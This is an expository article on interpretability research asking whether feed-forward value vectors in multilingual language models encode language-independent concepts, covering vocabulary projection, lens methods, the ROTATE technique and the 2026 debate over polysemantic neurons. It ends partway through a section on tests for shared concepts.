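# Whether feed-forward layer outputs in language models encode language-independent concepts

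## Feed-forward layers, token vocabularies and the question

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which stack many attention layers and feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of small units called neurons, and each active neuron makes some tokens more likely to come next and others less likely. If a neuron in a multilingual model makes "dog" more likely, it may be adding something like the word's meaning, in which case it should also favour Spanish "perro" and German "Hund". Alternatively, it may favour only the English word.

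A real neuron comes close to this example. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, searched the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, for ones that matched the token "dog", and found a clear candidate in layer 26. Its weights also matched "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. When Davies held the neuron at strongly positive values, the probability that "dog" would follow "My favourite animal is" rose above 0.9, and strongly negative values reduced it to zero. This is suggestive but leaves the question open. Davies identified the matching tokens from the weights that determine when the neuron responds, not from the vector it adds to the model's state. The prompts were also all in English, so the experiment could not show whether the same neuron would make a Spanish sentence end in "perro".

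### Tokens and a shared vocabulary

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a finite list, the vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry, while the tokenizer splits rarer words into several fragments. Llama 3.1 uses a single vocabulary of 128,256 entries for all languages. The entries aren't labeled by language. For example, the string "chat" has the same entry whether it means a cat in French or a conversation in English.

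Languages do not get equal shares of a token vocabulary. Developers derive the vocabulary from a sample of text, and *MoTo* (2026) points out that a language that dominates the sample will dominate the vocabulary, however large the vocabulary is. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) also attributes the over- and under-representation of languages to unequal tokenizer training data. A poorly covered language needs more tokens for the same text. In the tests of *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), every non-English language needed more tokens than English under every tokenizer. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The alphabet is only part of the explanation, since Yoruba, which uses Latin script, had the highest ratio under GPT-4o's tokenizer.

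If the vocabulary has no single entry for the Bengali word for dog, a neuron cannot promote that word in one step. It can only promote the first fragment, which may also begin many unrelated words. Therefore, if a neuron promotes no Bengali tokens, that is weak evidence that it is unrelated to dogs in Bengali.

The text used to train the model is just as uneven. *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models* (Bhattacharya and Bojar, 2023) reports that XGLM, an older multilingual model covering 30 languages, was trained on 803.5 billion tokens of English and 8.6 billion of Czech, a ratio of about 93 to 1. The more recent *MrBERT* (2026), a multilingual model that represents text rather than generating it, has a similarly uneven training set of 6.11 trillion tokens, including 4.12 trillion in English, 524 billion in Spanish and 638 million in Irish. A model trained on such data has far more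 opportunity to develop neurons for English words than for Irish ones, and even a representation that several languages share might be biased towards English.

### The residual stream and the unembedding matrix

The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. This vector starts as a stored representation of the token at that position, and every layer computes an output from it and adds that output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the original token representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

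Attention layers move information from one position to another. In a sentence such as "The dog, which had slept all day, began to", attention can carry information about the dog to the last position, where the model must choose the next word. Feed-forward layers handle each position separately, so a feed-forward neuron can respond only to what the residual stream already contains at its own position. Because of attention, this may include both the topic of the sentence and its language. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

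After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If $e_w$ is the row for token $w$, the score of that token is

$$\text{score}(w) = e_w \cdot x_{\text{final}}$$

and a standard function, the softmax, turns all the scores into probabilities. (Most models also rescale the vector just before this step.) "Dog", "perro" and "Hund" each have a row of their own. Nothing in the architecture forces the three rows to point in similar directions, so any similarity between them comes from training. And since the final vector is a sum, researchers can multiply any single part of it by the same matrix to see which tokens that part favours, a procedure known as vocabulary projection.

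### What a neuron adds

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the computation of a feed-forward layer as a weighted sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector that enters the layer, and the sum runs over the layer's neurons. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which holds its input weights, and a value vector $v_i$, which has the same dimension as the residual stream vector and is fixed after training. The dot product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points in the direction of the key, and the activation function $f$ converts it into the neuron's activation $m_i$. The layer multiplies each value vector by its neuron's activation, adds up the results and passes the total to the residual stream. Some models also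 include constant bias terms, which do not affect the role of the value vectors. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the formula with these terms.

The terms "key" and "value" come from a comparison with a memory in which a key retrieves a stored value. In their 2020 study, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the passages that most activated particular keys. One key responded to passages about television shows, and another to text that broke off partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so hundreds of value vectors contributed to the layer's output.

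A neuron's key and value can differ in whether they are specific to one language. A neuron might become active whenever a text is about dogs, in any language, and then add a vector that raises the score of only the English word. Another might respond only to English text but raise the scores of the words for dog in ten languages. Evidence about when a neuron is active therefore cannot establish what its value vector encodes.

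### Gated neurons and negative activations

The model in the 2020 study used an activation function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Its neurons could add their value vectors or stay silent. Current models mostly use a gated form that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several versions. In the version known as SwiGLU, the activation is a product:

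$$m_i = \text{Swish}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Each neuron now has two input vectors, the gate $g_i$ and the linear input $u_i$, which together serve as the key. It still has one value vector, and the weighted sum above is unchanged. Shazeer found that the gated versions improved results but offered no explanation. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated form, used in models including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Google's Gemma models use a similar form, GeGLU.

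With this change, $m_i$ can be strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that this happens when the gate term is strongly positive and the linear term strongly negative. The layer then subtracts the value vector, which lowers the scores of tokens that a positive activation would raise, and vice versa. They describe a neuron in the open model OLMo-7B that promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if its activation is positive. They also note that flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. Which end of a value vector counts as positive is therefore an arbitrary result of training, and a reader who looks only at the highest-scoring tokens can miss more important ones at the other end.

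*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses separate descriptions for the positive and negative activations of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Some newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits the feed-forward layer into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so only the neurons in those blocks contribute to the sum.

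### Three meanings of "output"

The "output" of a feed-forward layer can refer to three things. The first is a value vector $v_i$, which is a fixed part of the model. The second is a scaled value vector $m_i v_i$, which is one neuron's contribution on a particular input and which Geva and colleagues (2022) call a "sub-update". The third is the sum of these scaled vectors over all neurons, which is what the layer adds to the residual stream. The term "feed-forward output" fits this sum best.

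A hypothetical layer with two active neurons shows how much these can differ. The value vector $v_1$ raises the scores of the words for "dog" in three languages, and $v_2$ raises the scores of Spanish words regardless of their meaning. On some input, the neurons' activations are 3 and 2. The table gives the effect on each token's score.

| Token | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $3v_1$ | $2v_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
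| dog | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| perro | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Hund | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| gato (cat) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

One neuron contributes a meaning and the other a language, and the Spanish word "perro" appears only when the layer adds their outputs. Someone who saw only the sum would conclude that the layer encodes "perro", although neither neuron does on its own.

In real layers, too, the token that the whole layer favours most is often not the top token of any of its value vectors. This was true of at least about 68% of examples in the 2020 study by Geva and colleagues. In the 2022 paper, the sum was also harder to interpret than the individual vectors. Annotators could connect 36.7% of the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors with a recognisable concept, but only 11.8% of the top tokens of whole-layer outputs, once function words and punctuation were left out.

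Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They looked for the smallest set of components that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the components were neuron activations than when they were coordinates of the layer's summed output. They hypothesise that neurons are natural units because the activation function acts on each one separately, whereas the coordinates of the sum are not natural units. All this evidence favours asking the question about single value vectors first, provided the answer is not taken to describe the whole layer.

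### Why the answer matters

If "dog" and "perro" depend on the same value vectors, a model can use what it learned from English text when it writes in Spanish, or in a language with far less training text, such as Czech. The model would need another way to transfer that knowledge if each language had its own neurons. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracks this sharing during training by measuring whether the neurons most selective for a concept in one language are also the most selective for it in others.

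Editing raises the same issue. Davies describes an earlier method that removes a model's knowledge of a concept by altering the weights of a single neuron. If that neuron is used only for the English word, the edit could leave the knowledge intact for anyone who asks in German, and a developer who tested it only in English would not notice.

Researchers may also describe a neuron incorrectly. Arora and colleagues use short English descriptions written by a language model and selected for how well they predict the neuron's activations. When they traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they used these descriptions to label one early neuron for "capital" as English-specific and another as multilingual. But such descriptions can miss what a neuron does. One neuron's description concerns the word "and" before lists, yet in addition problems that neuron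 contributed almost exclusively when the answer ended in 1. Similarly, if the describing model saw only English passages, "responds to the word dog" might fit all of them and still be wrong about the neuron.

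## How a value vector is read as a list of promoted tokens

A value vector is a list of numbers, 768 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. No single number stands for a word. Vocabulary projection makes the vector readable by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix.

### From a vector to a ranking

Suppose that $x$ is the residual stream vector entering a feed-forward layer, $o$ is the layer's output and $E$ is the unembedding matrix. The layer replaces $x$ with $x + o$. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, and $o$ is the sum of the scaled value vectors, so

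$$E(x + o) = Ex + Eo = Ex + \sum_i m_i\, E v_i$$

Each neuron therefore adds its own set of token scores to a running total. Neuron $i$ changes the score of token $w$ by $m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$. The softmax then takes the exponential of every score, which turns added terms into multiplied ones. With only this neuron's contribution included, the probability of $w$ is

$$p(w \mid x + m_i v_i) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)}{Z}$$

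where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over the whole vocabulary. So the neuron multiplies the unnormalised probability of each token by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$.

Geva and colleagues, who set out this derivation in 2022, split the exponent into two parts. The "static score" $e_w \cdot v_i$ depends only on the model's weights, while the "dynamic coefficient" $m_i$ depends on the input but is the same for every token. Multiplying $E$ by $v_i$ gives the static scores for all tokens, and sorting these scores ranks the vocabulary, with the promoted tokens at the top.

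A made-up model with four tokens shows the arithmetic. The neuron's activation is first 2 and then −2.

| Token | Score from $x$ | Static score | Probability before | Factor at $m=2$ | Probability at $m=2$ | Probability at $m=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1.0 | 19.7% | 7.39 | 63.1% | 1.6% |
| perro | 0 | 0.8 | 7.2% | 4.95 | 15.6% | 0.9% |
| cat | 1 | 0.2 | 19.7% | 1.49 | 12.7% | 8.1% |
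| the | 2 | −0.5 | 53.4% | 0.37 | 8.5% | 89.4% |

For "dog", multiplying the static score of 1 by the activation of 2 gives a factor of $e^2$, or 7.39. This raises the token's unnormalised probability from $e^1$ to $e^3$, about 20.1. The four unnormalised probabilities now add up to 31.8, so "dog" has a probability of 63%.

The probability of "cat" falls even though its static score is positive and its factor is above 1. This is because $Z$ has grown from 13.8 to 31.8, and a token's probability rises only if its factor exceeds the ratio of the two, about 2.3. Adding the same constant to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between tokens matter, and zero is not a meaningful boundary in these lists. A list can also contain a translation and still favour one language. Here the neuron promotes both words for dog, but it also raises the odds of "dog" against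 "perro" from 2.7 to about 4.

When the activation is −2, every factor turns into its reciprocal. "Dog" and "perro" almost disappear and "the" rises to 89%, although the value vector and its ranking have not changed. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, never goes below about −0.17, but Geva and colleagues still found neurons with negative activations among the ten largest contributors to some of its layer outputs. In gated models the effect can be much larger. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" to the model's prediction, both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so "John" is at the bottom of its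 value vector's ranking.

### From the logit lens to single neurons

The best-known early use of this multiplication inside a model is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in August 2020 in *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*. (A logit is a token's score before the softmax.) The lens takes the residual stream vector $x^\ell$ at some middle layer $\ell$ and treats it as though it were the final one:

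$$p^\ell = \text{softmax}(E x^\ell)$$

This gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. Repeating the process at each layer shows how the prediction develops.

The logit lens is applied to the running total, whereas the 2020 study of feed-forward layers as key-value memories (published in 2021) applied the same multiplication to single value vectors. In the upper layers, the resulting scores resembled predictions of the next token. Geva and colleagues found patterns in vectors from every layer in 2022, and concluded that the vectors promote general concepts rather than particular next tokens. They also made the additive argument above, which explains why the projection of a single vector is informative about the prediction.

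The token list of a value vector depends only on the model's weights, whereas a logit-lens reading also depends on a position in a particular text. A researcher can therefore print the lists for all the model's neurons without running any text through it. This is a large advantage for multilingual work because the lists do not depend on which languages the researcher tests. However, a list alone does not show when, or whether, its neuron is active.

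### What annotators found in the lists

Geva and colleagues tested whether people could interpret such rankings. They used a 12-layer GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments, and a 16-layer model they call WikiLM, with a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer, 120 from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that covered at least 4 of each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens. They described each pattern and classified it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). For WikiLM, they also used a class for names. Each vector took 8.5 minutes on average.

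Some lists were easy to read. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", and another promoted "which", "whose", "whom" and other relative words. The annotators associated 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 55.1% in WikiLM with a pattern. This share ranged across layers from 20% to 65% in GPT-2 and from 40% to 70% in WikiLM. They found an average of 1.1 patterns per vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM.

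People readily see patterns in noise, so the annotators also worked on lists from random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. They found patterns for 16% of the tokens in GPT-2 and 22.7% in WikiLM, so a good part of the headline figures could come from the annotators rather than the model. The gap between real and random vectors was much clearer for semantic patterns alone. In GPT-2, the annotators assigned 24.9% of the real vectors' top tokens to semantic patterns, against 4% for random vectors. In WikiLM, they found no semantic or syntactic pattern in any random vector.

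In GPT-2, single value vectors lead whole-layer outputs (36.7% against 11.8%) only when function words and punctuation are excluded. When those patterns count, layer outputs lead by 46% to 37%. The sum of the thousands of scaled value vectors in a layer evidently promotes many words like "the" and "of", which form a pattern but carry little meaning. In WikiLM, single vectors lead either way, by 55.1% to 39.4% with function words and 55.1% to 19.7% without.

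Geva and colleagues think their figures underestimate how many vectors carry a concept, because the tokens come without context, many are fragments, and some patterns require knowledge that an annotator may lack (their example is villages in Europe near rivers). This is plausible, but annotation errors could also make the figures too high. In their published example, 24 of the 30 tokens fit a theme of position and direction, among them "front", "rear", "upstream" and "northbound". The annotation also includes a second pattern, naming, that covers only three tokens ("Name", "surname" and "name"), although the stated minimum is four.

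WikiLM was trained on English Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2 on web pages that were almost entirely in English, which limits what the study can show about language independence. A vector that promotes "coffee" and "tea" in such a model could not have systematically promoted their Spanish equivalents. The result therefore establishes that value vectors can group tokens by meaning, but leaves open whether the groups cross languages. Lists from multilingual models provide separate evidence on that question.

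### Whether the promoted tokens matter to the prediction

A readable list could still be irrelevant to what the model writes. Geva and colleagues examined this in a larger, 24-layer GPT-2 and in WikiLM, using 2,000 passages. They looked at cases where a feed-forward layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place or moved the leading token down. In each case, they took the ten value vectors that contributed most.

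Tokens that rose to first place had been strongly promoted by at least one of these vectors. Their highest score averaged 8.5 in GPT-2, compared with 4.0 for tokens that lost first place. The tokens that lost had mean scores close to zero, so in most cases the layer had not suppressed them and other tokens had overtaken them. This supports reading the top of the list, at least for models like these. The pattern did not hold in the last layers, where a few vectors had extreme effects in both directions. These vectors, 1.7% of the total in GPT-2, promoted either rare tokens or very common ones. The researchers suggest that some of the rare-token vectors pass on an existing prediction without changing its leading candidates, a function that a reader could not guess from the tokens they promote.

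The ten largest contributors usually accounted for about 5% of a layer's total contribution, measured by the lengths of the scaled vectors, and for more than 10% in some layers. That is far above their share of the neurons (0.24%), but most of the output comes from the thousands of smaller terms.

An intervention gives more direct evidence. The researchers searched the token lists for words such as "safe" and "peace", picked ten value vectors whose lists looked coherent, and held the activations of the corresponding neurons at 3 while GPT-2 wrote. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Ten vectors that an automatic toxicity scorer had merely rated as harmless reduced it only to 52.7%. So the themes that people saw in the lists predicted a change in GPT-2's behaviour. The intervention also raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure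 of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 21.7 to 25.3.

### Where the projection is weak

Apart from a normalisation step, the derivation is exact for a vector added to the residual stream just before the unembedding matrix. It is an approximation for every other vector.

The problem is worst in early layers. A vector added in layer 3 passes through dozens of other layers before the model computes any token scores, and nothing in the architecture requires layer 3 to use directions that line up with the output vocabulary. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to represent incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones, so a direction that stands for "dog" at the input also raises the score of "dog" at the output. Llama 3.1 uses separate matrices, which is why Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, chose layers 4 and 18 for their main tests on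 Gemma but only middle-to-late layers, 18 and 22, on Llama. GPT-2 also shares one matrix, which may help explain why annotators found patterns even in its first layers.

The second difficulty is layer normalisation, a step in which the model rescales the residual stream before using it. Dividing the whole vector by one number changes the size of the scores but not their order. However, the step also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight, and in GPT-2 it subtracts the vector's mean and adds a learned constant, all of which can change the order. Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 tokens of each GPT-2 value vector with and without normalisation and found an average overlap of 64.5%. They divided the number of shared tokens by the number of different tokens in the two lists together, so this means about 23 or 24 of the 30 tokens were shared. Random vectors had almost no overlap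 with the real ones. A broad theme would usually survive normalisation, but whether a particular word appears is less reliable. If the only foreign-language token in a list is in 28th place, a slightly different calculation may leave it out.

The projection also leaves out everything that later layers do with the vector. A value vector from layer 10 becomes part of the input to every attention and feed-forward layer after it. It might have no visible token pattern but activate a neuron in layer 20 that strongly promotes "dog", or a later layer might cancel it. These indirect effects matter because the model's prediction often changes in late layers. In 34% of 10,000 examples, the 24-layer GPT-2 did not reach its final prediction until the last layer.

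One remedy is the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each layer $\ell$, they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ that convert the residual stream at that layer into the form it typically has at the end:

$$p^\ell = \text{softmax}\big(E(A_\ell x^\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, until the probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final prediction. A researcher can then rank tokens by $E A_\ell v_i$ instead of $E v_i$. This corrects the main weakness of the plain logit lens, which ignores systematic changes of directions between layers. But the conversion is learned from correlations. If texts about dogs usually go on to mention owners, the trained matrix may turn a "dog" direction partly into an "owner" direction, whether or not the later layers do so. Since the conversion is trained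 on whole residual stream vectors, it may also be less accurate for a single neuron's contribution.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each coordinate of the final vector changes after a tiny change in each coordinate of an earlier one. According to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the method multiplies a vector by this table and then applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. The result includes effects that pass through later layers, at least for small changes.

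The derivatives differ from one text to another, so the J-lens averages them over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy values at some positions corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar positions, calculates a table for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. But both versions use a single conversion per layer, and an average cannot represent a later neuron that passes on a signal in Spanish text and blocks it in English. Applying the method to a multilingual model would also require choosing which languages to average over.

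### Separating the contents of a mixed vector

Even a perfect projection can give a confusing list if the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it takes part in several unrelated concepts. Its value vector may then blend several directions. The strongest direction can fill the top 30 places and hide the others, or every direction can contribute a few tokens to a list without a clear theme.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva developed a method called ROTATE to separate such blends. It starts from a statistic, the kurtosis of the token scores, which measures how much of their variation comes from a few extreme values:

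$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{w}\left(\frac{z_w - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

Here $z_w$ is the score of token $w$, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of zero. If 1% of tokens scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the kurtosis would be 95, and if the tokens were split evenly between 1 and 0, it would be −2. A high kurtosis therefore indicates that the vector strongly affects a small set of tokens and barely affects the others.

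Avrahamy and colleagues found that this "vocabulary kurtosis" tends to be higher for value vectors with a single clear concept. Earlier work had identified neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B whose value vectors have coherent token lists and whose removal damages the model's knowledge of the concept. The median kurtosis for these neurons was higher than that of 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo. In OLMo 2 7B, the median across value vectors was near zero at the start of training, rose sharply early on, and ended up highest in the middle layers (about 15 to 20) and the last ones. This is further evidence that vocabulary projection is less informative in early layers.

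Kurtosis measures how concentrated a vector's effect is on a few tokens, but not whether those tokens are related in meaning. A vector that promotes "dog" in ten languages could have the same kurtosis as one that promotes ten unrelated words. The researchers ran into this problem when their search kept converging on "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that rarely occurred in training and have abnormal weights. They had to exclude these tokens from the start.

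ROTATE looks for a direction $u$ that is close to the original vector $v$ but has a higher kurtosis. It obtains $u$ by reflecting $v$, which preserves its length, and adjusts the reflection step by step to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(Eu)\big) + 1 - \cos(u, v)$$

The first term rewards a concentrated token list and the second penalises a direction that strays from the neuron. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After finding a direction, the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis, and searches again. Without masking, repeated searches found almost the same direction. The researchers ran 50 rounds for every vector and call the resulting directions "vocabulary channels".

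Their example is a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. When its activation is positive, its channels promote "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and the brackets that close a line of code. When the activation is negative, they promote "wasn't" and "didn't", words for waiting, and a group containing "until", "Till", Spanish "hasta" and French "jusqu". A single ranking of this value vector would mix all of these.

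To test whether output channels are separate, the researchers removed one channel from a value vector by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along it. They then inserted the vector as if it were a token into a prompt that repeats each item (cat→cat, 135→135, hello→hello), and let the model continue. Removing a channel reduced the frequency of that channel's top tokens by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel of the same neuron raised it by 14% to 24%. On average, one concept can be deleted from a value vector without deleting the others.

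This evidence has some limits. The increases of 14% to 24% have standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points, so individual channels often affected each other considerably. The researchers also had to enlarge the vectors several hundred times to bring them into the normal range for token representations. And because each channel's tokens are defined as those its direction promotes, subtracting the direction was likely to reduce them. The experiment tested what description the model can generate when it receives the vector directly, not what the neuron contributes while the model writes about dogs.

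In a check on the neurons' input weights, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the original vector, and their median rank was 122,302 in a vocabulary of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds material that the ordinary projection misses. However, tokens chosen at random would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the ranks alone do not rule out directions that have little to do with the neuron. Better support comes from removing a channel from the same kind of input weights, which brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts that matched that channel and left it almost unchanged on other texts.

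ROTATE can find only directions that line up with tokens. Some neurons adjust the model's confidence or track a token's position in the text, and Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover them. Such a neuron may have no readable channel even though it has a function, because that function does not correspond to particular tokens.

### The 2026 dispute over mixed neurons

ROTATE assumes that most neurons are mixed, as most of the field did until recently. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons because they rarely occur together. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce the early evidence for superposition.

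In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A seemingly arbitrary mixture is often a concept that grew by small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

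The 90% figure depends on how one counts, as Cammarata says. Including weak activations adds more loosely related topics, and the count also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages are treated as one thing. For a neuron that responds to both "dog" and "perro", that choice determines whether it counts as responding to one concept or two. The estimate can't be used as evidence that such neurons encode a language-independent concept, because it depends partly on a prior decision about what counts as one concept.

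Goodfire's more technical companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and supports a more moderate conclusion. The researchers traced which earlier components activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's selected expert blocks to zero for each token raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

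Critics mainly object to the scope of the conclusions. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. In a more specific reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 against 37.9% in the smallest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. Even if each value vector were easy to read, explaining one prediction of a large model would require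 combining more of them.

Most of this debate concerns what activates a neuron and what role it plays in a circuit. Shone and Dunlap's work, published by Anthropic in November, is more relevant to value vectors because it examines what neurons contribute to the output. Using the J-lens to read the vectors, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds generally, changing directions between layers are a less serious problem than they seemed, although the earliest layers may be an exception.

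The "John" neuron activates on text about password crackers and Gospel writers. These topics are unrelated, so a list of the activating texts would suggest polysemanticity, but the neuron promotes the same name in both cases. Although the promoted tokens have a single clear theme, it would be a stretch to say that the value vector encodes a concept, since one John is a program, the other is a person, and they share only a spelling.

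In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used value vectors to change models' behaviour. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then added those neurons' value vectors to the residual stream. This steered models about as well as methods that need training. This result and the earlier toxicity experiment are good evidence that such readings reflect what the vectors do in the model, at least for the neurons researchers choose to test.

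These results appear to conflict with ROTATE, which extracts dozens of channels from a vector. Much of the conflict comes from how the studies count. ROTATE runs for a fixed 50 rounds on every neuron, so the number of channels is not a count of concepts. In one Llama neuron, three of the output channels promote "follow", "orders" and "obedience", which most people would call one theme. In a Gemma neuron, however, the output channels include riding, parents and machinery, which have no obvious common theme. The studies also read the vectors in different ways, and none of them establishes how common neurons like the Gemma one are in a multilingual model.

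Even a neuron that represents a single concept might promote a list that includes unrelated tokens. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers compress many features into overlapping directions in the residual stream rather than in the neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, and overlap in both places would create too much interference. The size of the vocabulary makes some overlap unavoidable. Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 unembedding rows in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where at most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another. A value vector that points exactly along the row for "dog" must therefore also change the scores of many other tokens. Some of these will be related words and translations, and others may be affected only because their rows happen to point in a similar direction.

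## What would count as a language-independent concept

Because unembedding rows overlap, a list containing "dog", "perro" and "Hund" can arise in several ways, only some of which involve a language-independent concept. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, use "concept" for a mental representation that different words express across languages. This definition suits a bilingual person, but for a value vector researchers need one based on what they can observe: which tokens the vector promotes, when its neuron is active, and how altering the vector changes the model's text.

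### Four kinds of value vector

Readable token lists come in at least four kinds. The table gives a made-up example of each.

| Kind | Promoted tokens | What the tokens share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concept | dog, perro, Hund, chien, собака, puppy | One meaning in many languages |
| Single-language concept | dog, puppy, hound, kennel, leash | One meaning in one language |
| Language direction | pero, muy, cuando, perro, ventana | One language, whatever the meaning |
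| Spelling | disco, distance, disagree, Distrikt, disque | The letters "dis" |

Only the first list is a candidate for a language-independent concept, but annotators in the 2022 study would have found a "concept" in all four, because any pattern shared by four top tokens qualified. The instructions Geva and colleagues gave annotators list words starting with "dis-" as an example, alongside plurals and animals. "Spanish words" would also qualify. The rule made sense for models trained on English, but annotators applying it to a multilingual model could find concepts everywhere even if none of them crossed languages.

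Many real vectors probably fall between these kinds. A vector that gives "dog" a score of 6 and "perro" a score of 1 mainly promotes an English word, and there is no obvious score for "perro" at which the vector would start to encode a shared concept. The kinds are therefore useful as reference points, but a measurement has to allow for degrees between them.

### Three tests

The output test applies to the value vector alone. A vector passes if it promotes the translations of a word together, and promotes them more than it promotes other words in the same languages. Without the second condition, a vector that promotes non-English words in general would pass, because it promotes "perro" and "Hund" along with thousands of unrelated words.

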